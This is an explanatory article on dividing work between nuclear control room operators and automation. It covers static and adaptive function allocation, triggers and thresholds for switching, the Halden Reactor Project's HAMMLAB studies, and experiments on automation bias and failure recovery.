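# Static and adaptive allocation of function in nuclear control rooms, and the Halden Reactor Project studies

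## What it means to divide work between operators and automation

Allocation of function means deciding which work in a system people do and which work machines do. In a nuclear power plant, the people are the control room crew, and the machines are the controllers, protection systems and computer programs. Designers usually set a static allocation, which is decided before the plant starts up and doesn't change afterward. An adaptive allocation changes while the plant is running. For example, a computer might take over a routine task from a busy operator and give it back an hour later. Researchers have studied since the 1970s whether people work better when the division can change, and many of the experiments with nuclear crews come from one laboratory in Halden, Norway.

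*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts from two considerations: whether a function needs complete automation, for example for safety, and whether complete automation is achievable. Few functions meet both conditions, so people and machines share most tasks.

### The crew and its machines

A typical crew has a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor, though titles and numbers vary. *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the NRC (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), divides the crew's work into a few generic tasks: monitoring the plant for abnormalities, working out what they mean, planning a response and carrying it out. Operators also spend effort on the interface, finding the right display and arranging what is on it.

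Feedwater control is a simple example of a task that either an operator or a machine can do. In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the reactor flows through tubes inside a large vessel, the steam generator, and boils the water around them. The steam drives the turbine, and feedwater pumps replace the water that boils away. The tubes can overheat if the water level drops too far, and moisture leaves with the steam if it rises too far. Holding the level by hand is difficult because cold feedwater shrinks the steam bubbles in the vessel, so the level can fall just after the operator adds water. An automatic controller can hold the level by moving a valve in response to several measurements. The NRC's *Steam Generator Water Level Control System* lists the level, the feedwater flow and the steam flow among them.

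The controller may not cover the whole power range. On one American reactor design, the System 80+, it worked between 5% and 100% of full power, with operators in control below 5%, according to the patent *Feedwater control over full power range for pressurized water reactor steam generators*. During a start-up, then, the crew first holds the level by hand and later switches the controller to automatic. The NRC training manual *Plant Operations* lists that switch among the start-up tasks, along with putting the control rods in automatic. After that, the operators mostly watch, though they can change the target level or take back control of the valve.

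A separate safety device backs up both of them. At many plants, auxiliary feedwater pumps start automatically when the level gets too low, and the NRC concluded that certain plants built by Babcock & Wilcox needed this automatic start or an acceptable substitute.

### Static allocation

Designers have chosen fixed divisions of work by comparing people with machines, by automating whatever they could, or by comparing costs. Inagaki (2003) takes this grouping from the systems engineer William Rouse in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the NRC report.

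Comparison allocation assigns each function to people or machines, depending on which does it better. Its best-known tool is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deductive reasoning (including calculation) and doing many things at once. If the list were applied to feedwater, the machine would control the valve and the operator would judge whether a strange level reading comes from a broken sensor.

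Critics cited by Inagaki found the list too general and lacking in numbers. Designers need data on how people and machines perform in the particular setting to use it properly, and those data mostly do not exist. The list is also dated because machines have overcome many of the limits they had in 1951. It is still influential, however. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* found few papers after 1983 that name the list explicitly, but nearly all the papers on keeping people involved reserved decisions for humans and gave routine work to machines.

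Leftover allocation automates every function that technology allows and gives operators the rest. Manual control below 5% power in the feedwater example looks like such a leftover, although the designers' reason for choosing that threshold is unclear from the patent's description. O'Hara and Higgins regard this approach as the worst case because it produces an ad hoc collection of tasks that may suit neither the operators' abilities nor their responsibility for the plant's safety. Inagaki adds that operators may be unsure whether a given function is theirs.

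Under economic allocation, a function stays with a person if automating it would cost more than employing someone to do it, even where the technology exists. In nuclear power this reasoning now tends to favour automation. O'Hara and Higgins quote a 2012 estimate that labour accounts for well over half of a typical plant's operating and maintenance costs, and they say designers of small modular reactors (units much smaller than today's large plants) are using automation to reduce that cost.

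### Level and degree of automation

Operators and automation can share a function. The level of automation is how much of a task the automation does, from none to all. For the tasks involved in following a procedure instruction, such as "if the steam generator level is below the limit, increase feedwater flow", O'Hara and Higgins use four levels: manual, advisory, shared and automatic.

- **Manual:** the operator reads the level, compares it with the limit and opens the valve.
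- **Advisory:** the computer reads and compares, then suggests more flow. The operator decides and opens the valve.
- **Shared:** the computer does some of the work, perhaps the reading, the comparison and the fine positioning of the valve, while the operator decides when to start.
- **Automatic:** the computer does everything and the operator watches.

Other scales divide the same range more finely. A ten-point scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, which Inagaki reproduces, has separate levels for a computer that acts unless the human vetoes it within a set time and for one that acts and reports only when asked. For plants, O'Hara and Higgins use five levels, from manual operation through shared operation, operation by consent and operation by exception to autonomous operation. In operation by consent, the automation acts when operators direct it to, while in operation by exception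 it runs by itself and needs their approval only for critical decisions.

The level of automation does not fully describe a design, because it also matters which part of the work is automated. Inagaki describes a common division of work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One computer might sort alarms without human help but leave all the decisions and valves to the crew. Another might also choose the response and move the valves. Both fully automate some of the work, but the second has a higher degree of automation. The degree rises with the level of automation and with how late in the sequence from sensing to acting the automation applies. It has no natural unit, so it is more a ranking than a measurement, and designs that automate different stages to different levels can be hard to rank. Researchers still use it when they study whether more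 automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails, a claim known as the routine-failure trade-off.

### How people lose track of an automated plant

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what the plant and its automation are doing, what this means and what will happen next. Suppose the water level in a steam generator is falling because a feedwater valve has stuck half open. An operator with good situation awareness has noticed the fall, understands its cause and expects the reactor to shut itself down soon unless someone restores the flow. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose work O'Hara and Higgins summarise, argued that automation affects situation awareness by changing people's vigilance, making them passive and altering the feedback they receive.

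The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been supervising automation detect problems and take over more slowly or less well than people who have been controlling the process themselves. For example, a feedwater valve might gradually deliver less water than its position should give. The controller compensates by opening the valve further, so the displayed level stays flat. An operator working the valve by hand would probably notice the extra opening early. A supervising operator may notice only when the valve is wide open and the level begins to drop, and then has to find the cause and take over with little margin left. Manual skills also fade when automation normally does the work, which makes taking over harder.

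Mode confusion is acting on a wrong belief about which mode or configuration the automation is in. A configuration is one particular division of work in an adaptive system. O'Hara and Higgins define modes as different ways of performing the same function, only one of which is active at a time, so an automatic system can change mode without changing its level of automation. *Feedwater Control System*, a set of NRC training slides, describes a controller with two automatic modes. The controller's signal also switches when the turbine trips (shuts down suddenly) and returns to normal when an operator presses an override. An operator who forgot that the signal had switched might wait for the controller to correct the water level in its usual way while it was following a different signal.

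All of these depend a good deal on the display. Studies that O'Hara and Higgins review trace a significant part of operators' difficulties to interfaces that make the automation's activity hard to see. A designer who wants to keep the crew informed can therefore try improving the display before changing the division of work. If an experiment changes both at once, it is hard to tell which helped.

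### The objection to a fixed division

Inagaki points out that even if a designer correctly compares people with automation and gives people only the functions they do better, that advantage may not hold at all times. Operators tire after long hours, and they may struggle under time pressure with a task they normally do well. A static allocation specifies who performs each function but not when that assignment should apply.

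Rouse came to the same view through a practical problem. In 1974 he worked on a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable actions that conflicted, and lists of strengths and weaknesses were little help. Rouse later recalled asking why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could do it acceptably in many situations.

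Inagaki uses airliners as an example. Pilots usually handle both steering and vertical control at take-off, may hand vertical control to automation during the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for landing. If each function had to stay with either the pilots or the automation for the whole flight, there would be four possible designs, and none would be practical.

A comparable case in a nuclear plant is the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets reactor water leak into the steam side. In the response described in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, the reactor will probably trip automatically, with the operator as backup. To isolate the damaged steam generator, the crew then has to stop its main feedwater, close its main steam isolation valve, drains and blowdown valves, and redirect auxiliary feedwater to the other steam generators, all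 in quick succession. Procedures dictate each action, so automation could take them over while the operator concentrates on decisions. A static allocation would have to give this work to the machine every time, which would leave the crew with less practice, or to the crew every time, however busy they were.

The feedwater controller's change from manual to automatic is a borderline case of adaptive allocation. The task passes from the crew to the controller, but on the System 80+ this happens at the edge of the range that the controller covers. Inagaki calls a change "adaptive" only if it follows a criterion, such as better performance, greater safety or a more manageable workload, and he excludes changes that the limits of the equipment force on the crew.

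The objection that a fixed division will sometimes be wrong is hard to dispute. It doesn't follow that a changing one will be wrong less often, because with each change the crew also has to keep track of who now holds which task. Of the 123 sources in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, 111 discussed ways of keeping people involved, and according to the review, all 111 favoured dynamic over static allocation. That agreement calls for some caution, because the review surveyed allocation methods across several industries, and the number of papers in favour doesn't show how large the benefit is or whether a licensed reactor crew would get it.

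### The Halden Reactor Project and HAMMLAB

Testing how to divide work between operators and automation requires crews and a plant that can fail without hurting anyone. The Halden Reactor Project has provided both for decades. It began in 1958 at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project* describes it as the agency's oldest joint project. The project centred on a research reactor inside a rock hillside, with a thermal power of 25 megawatts. While the reactor ran, roughly 60% of the research concerned fuels and hardware and 40% human factors, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Norway’s Halden reactor takes first step toward decommissioning* (2025).

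The control room research grew out of a programme on computer control that the members started in 1967. From 1973 to 1975, regular eight-hour shifts ran the Halden reactor from an experimental room with colour television screens, while the conventional control room next door was kept ready as a backup. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes* (2013), the members wanted more work on operators because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which poorly designed control room information played an important part. That work needed a new laboratory, and HAMMLAB, the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory, followed in 1983. It was built around a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant and can be operated by a crew.

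The laboratory's first test subjects were operators from the Halden reactor itself, who handled simulated disturbances with and without computerised support. They knew reactor work, but a research reactor differs greatly from a power station. The laboratory later acquired simulators more like its members' plants, including one in 2000 based on Forsmark 3 and another based on Ringhals 3, both in Sweden. IFE's *HAMMLAB* now lists three simulators: a pressurised water reactor, a Swedish boiling water reactor and an imagined plant with twelve small modular units. Professional crews run the simulated plant while researchers in a gallery control the scenario and insert faults. The researchers record speech, video, plant variables and every operator action, and can also track eye movements and measure brain and heart activity. Operators give their views in questionnaires and interviews, and subject-matter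 experts rate the crew's performance.

This effort is necessary because experts cannot reliably predict what crews will do. *What We Have Learned so Far About the Importance of MTO* (Bye, 2017) describes a case from a power plant's own training simulator, with that plant's licensed operators. After a loss of cooling water, the crews had to take manual control of feedwater, stop the reactor coolant pumps and start another pump within a few minutes, while also dealing with a failed electrical panel. The plant's instructors predicted that the crews would manage because they had trained for the general scenario, but none did so in time.

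Professional crews are scarce, however. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports one crew taking part in HAMMLAB studies in 2022 and seven in 2023, plus three crews who provided data at plant training simulators. Samples this small allow rich observation, but an experiment can easily miss a moderate effect, so a result of "no difference" needs careful interpretation.

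In June 2018 IFE's board decided to close the reactor permanently, after technical and financial difficulties. HAMMLAB runs on simulators and did not need the reactor, although, according to IFE's *UK joins the Halden HTO project*, some people doubted that any of the research could go on. Since January 2021 the human factors work has continued separately as the Halden HTO (human, technology and organisation) Project. Regulators, plant owners and suppliers, including the NRC, Ringhals and Framatome, fund it jointly. Its current mandate runs to December 2026 and includes studies of operators in highly automated plants and of crews working with adaptive procedures.

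## How adaptive allocation is meant to work

Adaptive allocation started as an idea for aircraft cockpits. A 1974 Air Force project had made Rouse doubt fixed divisions of work, and he first published the idea in 1976 and 1977. According to Inagaki, the 1977 version would shift tasks between a person and a computer from moment to moment to keep the person's workload near some optimal level. Workload here means how much of someone's attention and effort the current tasks take.

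*Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) quotes a list of requirements that Rouse had drawn up by 1988. The computer should help more when the person's performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and it should become simpler to deal with as the tasks get harder. It would also probably have to start the change itself, because a person who needs help has no time to arrange it. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on the idea in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them positive but still conservative.

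Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) repeated that recollection in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, an early full statement of the theory written for the US Navy. They compared several ways of deciding when the automation should take over, and admitted that nobody had yet reliably shown the approach to work in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit.

A Navy research programme of the same years set out to fill that gap. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, sorts possible designs by what triggers a change, how the work changes, and whether the task needs a routine response or fresh judgement each time. A computer can take over all or part of a task, or it can leave the task with the pilot but change its demands, for example by replacing a hand control with voice commands. Morrison's chart of the combinations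 marks those with little or no data.

### Configurations

An adaptive design needs at least two configurations and a rule for switching between them. In the steam generator tube rupture described earlier, a system for isolating the damaged steam generator might offer manual control, operation by consent and fully automatic operation. A crew might normally use operation by consent and switch to fully automatic operation when they have to deal with other alarms.

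O'Hara and Higgins discuss several choices in designing such a system, including whether to define the configurations in advance or let operators put them together on the spot. Predefined configurations are easy to select and the crew can train on each of them, but they may not quite fit the situation. Operators can build configurations that fit exactly, but this takes extra work, and no training programme could cover every configuration they might build. Designers also have to set a minimum time for a configuration to stay in effect. O'Hara and Higgins give no figure, but they expect rapid changes to make it hard to keep track of who is responsible for what.

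Adaptive allocation can also mean less automation. Operators may have information that the computer lacks, for example that a pump is about to come back from maintenance, and prefer to handle the next steps themselves. During a quiet shift they may want more to do, to stay alert and keep up their manual skills.

Some authors use "adaptive" only for changes the automation makes without being asked, and call changes the operator commands "adaptable". Morrison's definition requires the machine to have some autonomy in changing its own status, so it excludes a system that changes only on request. O'Hara and Higgins count the operator's command as one of several triggers, and they say most of the literature does the same. The difference matters when reading the evidence, because pilots who do well with automation they switch on themselves may not do well with automation that switches itself on.

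### What sets off a change

O'Hara and Higgins identify six classes of trigger that could suit a nuclear plant: operator command, operator state, operator performance, system state, events, and hybrids of these.

An operator command is the simplest trigger for a change in allocation. It needs no sensors and no theory of what the operator is thinking, and crews already use it for plant start-ups. But it relies on the operator noticing that a change would help. An operator may misread the situation and choose the wrong configuration, or be too overloaded to choose one. O'Hara and Higgins cite earlier research in which operators skipped this kind of action to save effort, so the lack of a request is poor evidence that a crew is coping.

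Triggers based on operator state are meant to detect overload, fatigue or poor situation awareness directly. Sensors can record heart rate, pupil size, eye movements or the brain's electrical activity. These signals are continuous, which is useful because a supervising operator can think hard for several minutes without touching a control. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that a useful workload measure must be both sensitive enough to pick up changes from moment to moment and diagnostic, showing which kind of effort is overloaded. For example, an operator whose eyes are fully occupied may have no trouble following a spoken message, so a measure that shows only "high workload" could trigger unnecessary help. In 1992 they thought researchers had made much more progress on sensitivity than on diagnosis.

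The same reading can also mean different things for different people. One operator may be near the limit while a more skilled colleague has plenty of capacity left, so Parasuraman and colleagues expected a system to need a profile of each person. People also manage their own workload by planning ahead and putting tasks off, so a reading that suggests a manageable workload could come from an operator who has postponed something important. Unlike a single-seat cockpit, a reactor control room has several operators, so it is also unclear whose reading should count. The turbine operator may be overloaded while the reactor operator is waiting for something to do.

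Performance is easier to observe. A computer can record missed steps, slow responses or deviations from a target, and increase the automation when they pass some limit. But the system then responds only after performance has got worse. The psychologist Mark Scerbo, cited by Prinzel, objected that such a system would be "entirely reactive". Good performance can also mislead, since people under pressure often keep up the most important task by neglecting others. Inagaki describes getting an earlier warning by watching a secondary task that the operator performs alongside the main one. If the secondary task slips first, the operator may be running out of spare capacity. This doesn't help much when the operator is mainly supervising and produces few actions to score.

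System-state triggers use the condition of the plant or its automation, such as a falling water level or a failed controller. Designers often use them as a proxy for the operator's state, adding automation in plant conditions they expect to be demanding. That expectation can be wrong, as the instructors' prediction was in the training simulator case described earlier. A faulty sensor can also trigger an unnecessary change in allocation.

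An event trigger responds to a recognisable occurrence, such as a reactor trip. The line between a state and an event is thin, since a low water level is a state and the trip that it causes is an event. Parasuraman and colleagues take three versions from earlier military work by Michael Barnes and Jeff Grossman. Applied to the tube rupture, they would work like this:

- **Emergency logic:** the computer isolates the steam generator without waiting for the crew.
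- **Executive logic:** the computer prepares the isolation and waits for an operator to approve it.
- **Automated display logic:** the computer handles the less important displays so that the crew can concentrate on the isolation.

Event triggers are relatively easy to build, and a crew can learn in advance what will happen. The designers of the US Navy's Aegis combat system kept the set of rules small so that the people setting it up could understand the consequences. But an event trigger produces the same response whether or not the operators are struggling. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that even simple rules may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

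Hybrid triggers combine classes of trigger to offset the weaknesses of each. For example, a system might increase automation after a reactor trip only if the crew also falls behind on the procedure. Requiring both conditions should prevent some unnecessary changes, but it brings back the delay of the performance trigger. If either condition is enough, help comes sooner but unnecessary changes become more common. Hybrids therefore still involve a trade-off between delay and unnecessary changes, although Parasuraman and colleagues expected them to make the best of each method.

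Some designs also use a model of the operator to interpret these signals. Inagaki describes one that compares the operator's actions with scripts for known tasks. If no script fits, the program searches for a plan that would explain the actions, and it passes any that remain unexplained to an error monitor. Such a model can detect trouble before the plant behaves abnormally. It may also classify an unfamiliar but sensible response as a mistake, which matters because operators are there largely to handle unfamiliar situations. O'Hara and Higgins do not treat models as a separate class, because a model can feed into a trigger based on the operator's state or performance, or on the system's state.

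### Setting the threshold

A measured trigger also needs an invoking threshold, the value at which the configuration changes. O'Hara and Higgins point out that a measure that fluctuates around its threshold could change the configuration every few seconds, and that physiological measures are especially prone to this because they can rise and fall quickly.

A hypothetical system measures an operator's workload every 10 seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. One design uses more automation when the reading is above 70 and less when it is below. Another raises the level of automation after three readings in a row above 75 and lowers it after three in a row below 60. Both start at the lower level of automation.

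| Time (seconds) | Workload reading | Single threshold | Three-reading rule |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | less | less |
| 10 | 72 | more | less |
| 20 | 68 | less | less |
| 30 | 73 | more | less |
| 40 | 69 | less | less |
| 50 | 74 | more | less |
| 60 | 76 | more | less |
| 70 | 78 | more | less |
| 80 | 77 | more | more |
| 90 | 72 | more | more |
| 100 | 64 | less | more |
| 110 | 58 | less | more |
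| 120 | 57 | less | more |
| 130 | 55 | less | less |

The single threshold switches six times in just over two minutes. For the first 50 seconds, the operator gains or loses a task at almost every reading, although workload has barely changed. The three-reading rule switches only twice, but help first arrives at 80 seconds instead of 10, after workload has peaked. The operator also gets the task back 30 seconds later than under the single threshold.

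The three-reading rule combines a gap between the thresholds with a waiting period. For these readings, either safeguard alone would have been enough. With only the gap, the system would raise the automation at 60 seconds and lower it at 110. With only the waiting period and a threshold of 70, it would raise the automation at 70 seconds and lower it at 120. The combined rule is slower than either one alone, but it protects better against a single false reading.

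The table does not show that helping the operator should reduce the workload that triggered the help. Suppose the reading would stay at 76 without help, and automation lowers it by 20 points. At 56, the system hands the task back after three readings. The reading then returns to 76, and after three more readings the system takes the task again. The configuration would change every 30 seconds even if the demands of the plant stayed constant. To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the reduction from automation, or the rule has to account for that reduction in some other way.

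Thresholds that stop the switching also make the system slower to respond, so the right setting depends on how quickly the situation can get worse. A delay of 70 seconds might not matter during a slow start-up, but it could use up much of the time a crew has if they must act within a few minutes.

### Keeping track of who has the task

A configuration change helps only if the operators know about it. O'Hara and Higgins want the interface to show which configuration is active and when it changes, and to let operators easily request or override a change. They expect adaptive systems to need more communication than static ones because responsibilities keep changing. This communication also takes attention, and if high workload triggers the change, the message announcing it arrives when the operator is least able to read it.

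Inagaki describes two ways for operators and automation to coordinate. In one, operators tell the computer what they plan to do, which gives both accurate information but adds to the operators' work. In the other, the computer predicts the operators' actions from a model and adjusts its own, which takes no effort from the operators but can surprise them when the model is wrong.

The surprise may come from a small misunderstanding of the rule. Suppose automation takes over a valve when the water level has been low for 30 seconds, but an operator believes the limit is 10 seconds. The operator reasonably stops controlling the valve after 10 seconds, and the automation takes over at 30 seconds as designed, so nobody controls the valve for the 20 seconds in between.

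More configurations create more chances for this kind of error. Inagaki illustrates this with a car's cruise control that keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. When another car cuts in, the driver may think the system is following the new car while it is still following the old one, and so fail to brake. Inagaki recommends listing every combination of what the automation is doing and what the driver thinks it is doing, then identifying those that could cause a collision.

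Mismatches between the actual configuration and the one the operator believes is active can be counted the same way. With two configurations, the operator can be wrong in two ways, by thinking the system is automatic when it is manual or manual when it is automatic. Three configurations allow six mismatches, because each can be mistaken for either of the others, and *n* configurations allow *n* × (*n* − 1). Three functions that can each be manual or automatic give eight configurations and 56 possible mismatches.

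These numbers count possible mismatches, not the probability of error. A clear display can make many mismatches unlikely, and some will be harmless. Still, the crew have more combinations to learn and get less practice in each, and the number of possible changes between configurations grows in the same way. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often do not know that one has happened. A designer who adds a configuration to better fit one situation therefore has to weigh that benefit against the extra confusion it may cause in all the others.

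### Who should be allowed to make the change

One argument for operator command is that operators are responsible for the safety of the plant, so it seems reasonable that they should control what the automation does. The aviation researchers Charles Billings and David Woods, whom Prinzel quotes, argued in 1994 that automation which adapts itself was a potentially serious threat to the authority pilots need for safe flight. Another argument is that a computer that can change the allocation on its own may do so because of a software error or bad data, so operators may feel they have to watch it constantly. That would add to the workload the system was supposed to reduce.

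However, Rouse argued that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. If requesting automation takes several steps, an operator may sensibly decide to carry on by hand, and the system will go unused in the situations it was designed for. A one-button command reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the operator still has to recognise the need for help.

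Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a more formal case for letting the machine act first. They distinguish two situations, which O'Hara and Higgins call alpha and beta errors. In an alpha error, the person hasn't made a response that the situation requires, as when a crew has not yet stopped feedwater to the damaged steam generator during a tube rupture. In a beta error, the person is making a response that doesn't fit the situation, as when the crew begins to isolate the wrong steam generator. In both cases, the designer can have the computer warn the person or intervene.

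Inagaki and Sheridan's own examples come from driving. For the alpha error, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver doesn't react. The computer must first detect the danger and then detect that the driver is not braking. If the two kinds of detection fail independently, the chance of preventing an accident is:

- **With a warning:** P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds to the warning)
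- **With automatic braking:** P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction)

Automatic braking can never do worse than the warning on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.80, the warning prevents about 74% of accidents and automatic braking about 93%. The calculation assumes the brakes work once the computer applies them.

The result covers only situations that are dangerous. The computer may also detect danger where there is none. A false warning is annoying, but sudden braking on a clear road could cause a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this risk, but their formulas do not include how often each situation occurs. If the computer wrongly detected danger in 1% of safe situations, and only one situation in a thousand were dangerous, it would brake wrongly about ten times for each time it braked correctly,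 with the other values unchanged. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong intervention is compared with a missed one, so the mathematics supports machine-initiated changes only where detection is very reliable or unnecessary action does little harm.

Waiting longer before intervening gives the computer more information and should reduce false alarms, but it leaves a person less time to respond to a warning. This is perhaps the strongest part of Inagaki and Sheridan's argument, because warnings cannot work well when the need for action becomes clear only once a person no longer has time to respond. They also argue that it makes little sense to blame operators for failing to act in an impossibly short time just because they formally had authority.

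Beta errors are harder to handle. In the driving example, the driver is about to change lanes and hasn't seen a faster car coming from behind. The computer has to infer the driver's intention early, perhaps from glances at the mirror, and then judge whether the move is safe. It can give a warning, make the steering wheel stiffer or block the manoeuvre. Blocking prevents the most accidents when the computer is right, but when the computer is wrong, it stops the driver from making a safe lane change. With a stiffer wheel, the driver can still change lanes by steering harder.

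In driving-simulator experiments described by Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept having a lane change blocked. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might be even less willing to accept blocking from a real one. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They favour letting either the human or the machine shift authority, with the human able to take it back.

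It is unclear how far this applies to a nuclear plant. Some plant protection, such as the automatic start of the auxiliary feedwater pumps, already resembles automatic braking. But a crew often has minutes to respond to a warning during an accident, while a driver may have a second or two. Inappropriate actions are also harder to define during an unusual plant failure than during a lane change, and blocking a correct action could be dangerous.

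A second calculation by Inagaki, about aircraft, suggests that whether the person or the computer should decide can change within a single task. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop or continue. Above a certain speed, the aircraft has to continue because there may not be enough runway left to stop. Inagaki's model compares the expected losses from right, wrong and late decisions. By this measure, the pilot should decide at speeds far below the limit, and the computer should decide very close to the limit if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

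Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki studied a similar question in a nuclear procedure in 2001. Inagaki reports that they used a computer model of the tasks in a steam generator tube rupture, including closing a valve and checking that it had closed, and varied the reliability of the operator and the automation. They compared automation that waited for approval, automation that went ahead unless the operator vetoed it in time, and automation that acted and then informed the operator. Allowing time for a veto gave the shortest expected completion time, while acting and then informing gave the lowest mental workload. The operators were simulated, and completion time and workload do not show whether a real crew would still understand what the automation had done when they had to take over.

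## Laboratory experiments on fixed levels of automation

There would be little reason to change the level of automation during operation if one fixed level worked well both while the automation ran properly and after it failed. Bainbridge (1983) suggested in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She was writing mainly about process plants, where normal running and shutdown may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual, so operators do the difficult work but get only occasional practice at it.

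Early experiments mostly compared people with and without automation. Around 1990, researchers began to vary how much the automation did and then make it fail, to find out whether a moderate amount was safer than a large one.

### Taking over from a failed aid

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to advise or decide. They varied how much control the person kept, and then the expert system failed. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected their situation awareness, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

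Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person can watch a program choose a route without taking in the facts they would need to choose it themselves. If that is right, telling operators to stay alert will not help much, and they need to keep making some of the decisions. Many researchers came to favour intermediate levels of automation for this reason.

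An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in 2001, which O'Hara and Higgins summarise, used a task closer to control room work. Students ran a simulated environmental control system with the help of a fault-management program. At the lowest level, the program guided them in finding the fault. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. At the highest level, it also carried out the actions unless the student overrode it within 45 seconds.

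In 10% of the trials, the program gave no help. Students who were used to the medium or high level of automation then did worse, while the performance of those used to the low level was more stable. This was partly because students looked at different information depending on the level. Those who had been finding faults themselves presumably already knew which readings to check.

A follow-up in 2002 partly contradicted this. People were better at taking over from the program that acted unless vetoed than from the one that only recommended actions, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, caution that the fixed veto interval changed the time pressure and that practice also had a strong effect. The interval may simply have given people a convenient moment to check the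 program's diagnoses.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

When an aid stops working, it is clear that the operator must take over, but this may not be clear when the aid gives a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without properly weighing other evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied it in 2008 by comparing four levels of automation. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the bias appeared in about half of the cases where it could have occurred. The 2012 paper gives a more detailed account of an experiment with the same four levels, which may be the same experiment.

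Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Any of nine malfunctions could occur in its oxygen or nitrogen supply. When an alarm sounded, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair, then control the affected system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. A control group of 14 did everything manually. The other three groups, also of 14, each had a different aid. The first aid gave only a diagnosis, the second also gave advice on what to do, and the third also carried out its advice once the student agreed.

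The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aids in the middle three. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed one at the end of the fourth block. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

| Aid | Mean time to identify a fault | Mean time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
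|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, advice and action | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

All three aids raised correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, compared with 91% in the manual group. The most automated aid reduced workload the most and was the fastest in the blocks in which the aids worked normally. But when the aids misdiagnosed a fault, between a third and a half of the students in each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 manual students misidentified the same fault.

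Students with the most automated aid were no more likely to make this error, contrary to what Manzey and colleagues expected, though groups of 14 are too small to settle the question. But when the most complex faults occurred, these students checked less carefully, more often skipping the control actions they needed to confirm the diagnosis.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every reading needed to recognize the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and seem not to have taken in what they saw. Designing a system so that operators have to open the right displays might therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

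When the aids were withdrawn in the last block, there was only weak evidence that students had lost skill. All the aided groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as at the start, and somewhat faster. Students who had used the two less automated aids also kept oxygen in range better than in the first block, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse.

### Pooling 18 experiments

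Single experiments of this size cannot establish whether there is a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch therefore pooled 18 experiments to test for it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

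Each experiment had to compare at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked manual work as 0 and the automated designs from 1 upwards by degree. None of the experiments compared a high level of automation at an early stage with a low level at a late stage, which would have been hard to rank.

They also ranked the conditions in each experiment by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction. They then averaged the taus across experiments for each outcome.

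| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not significantly |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |

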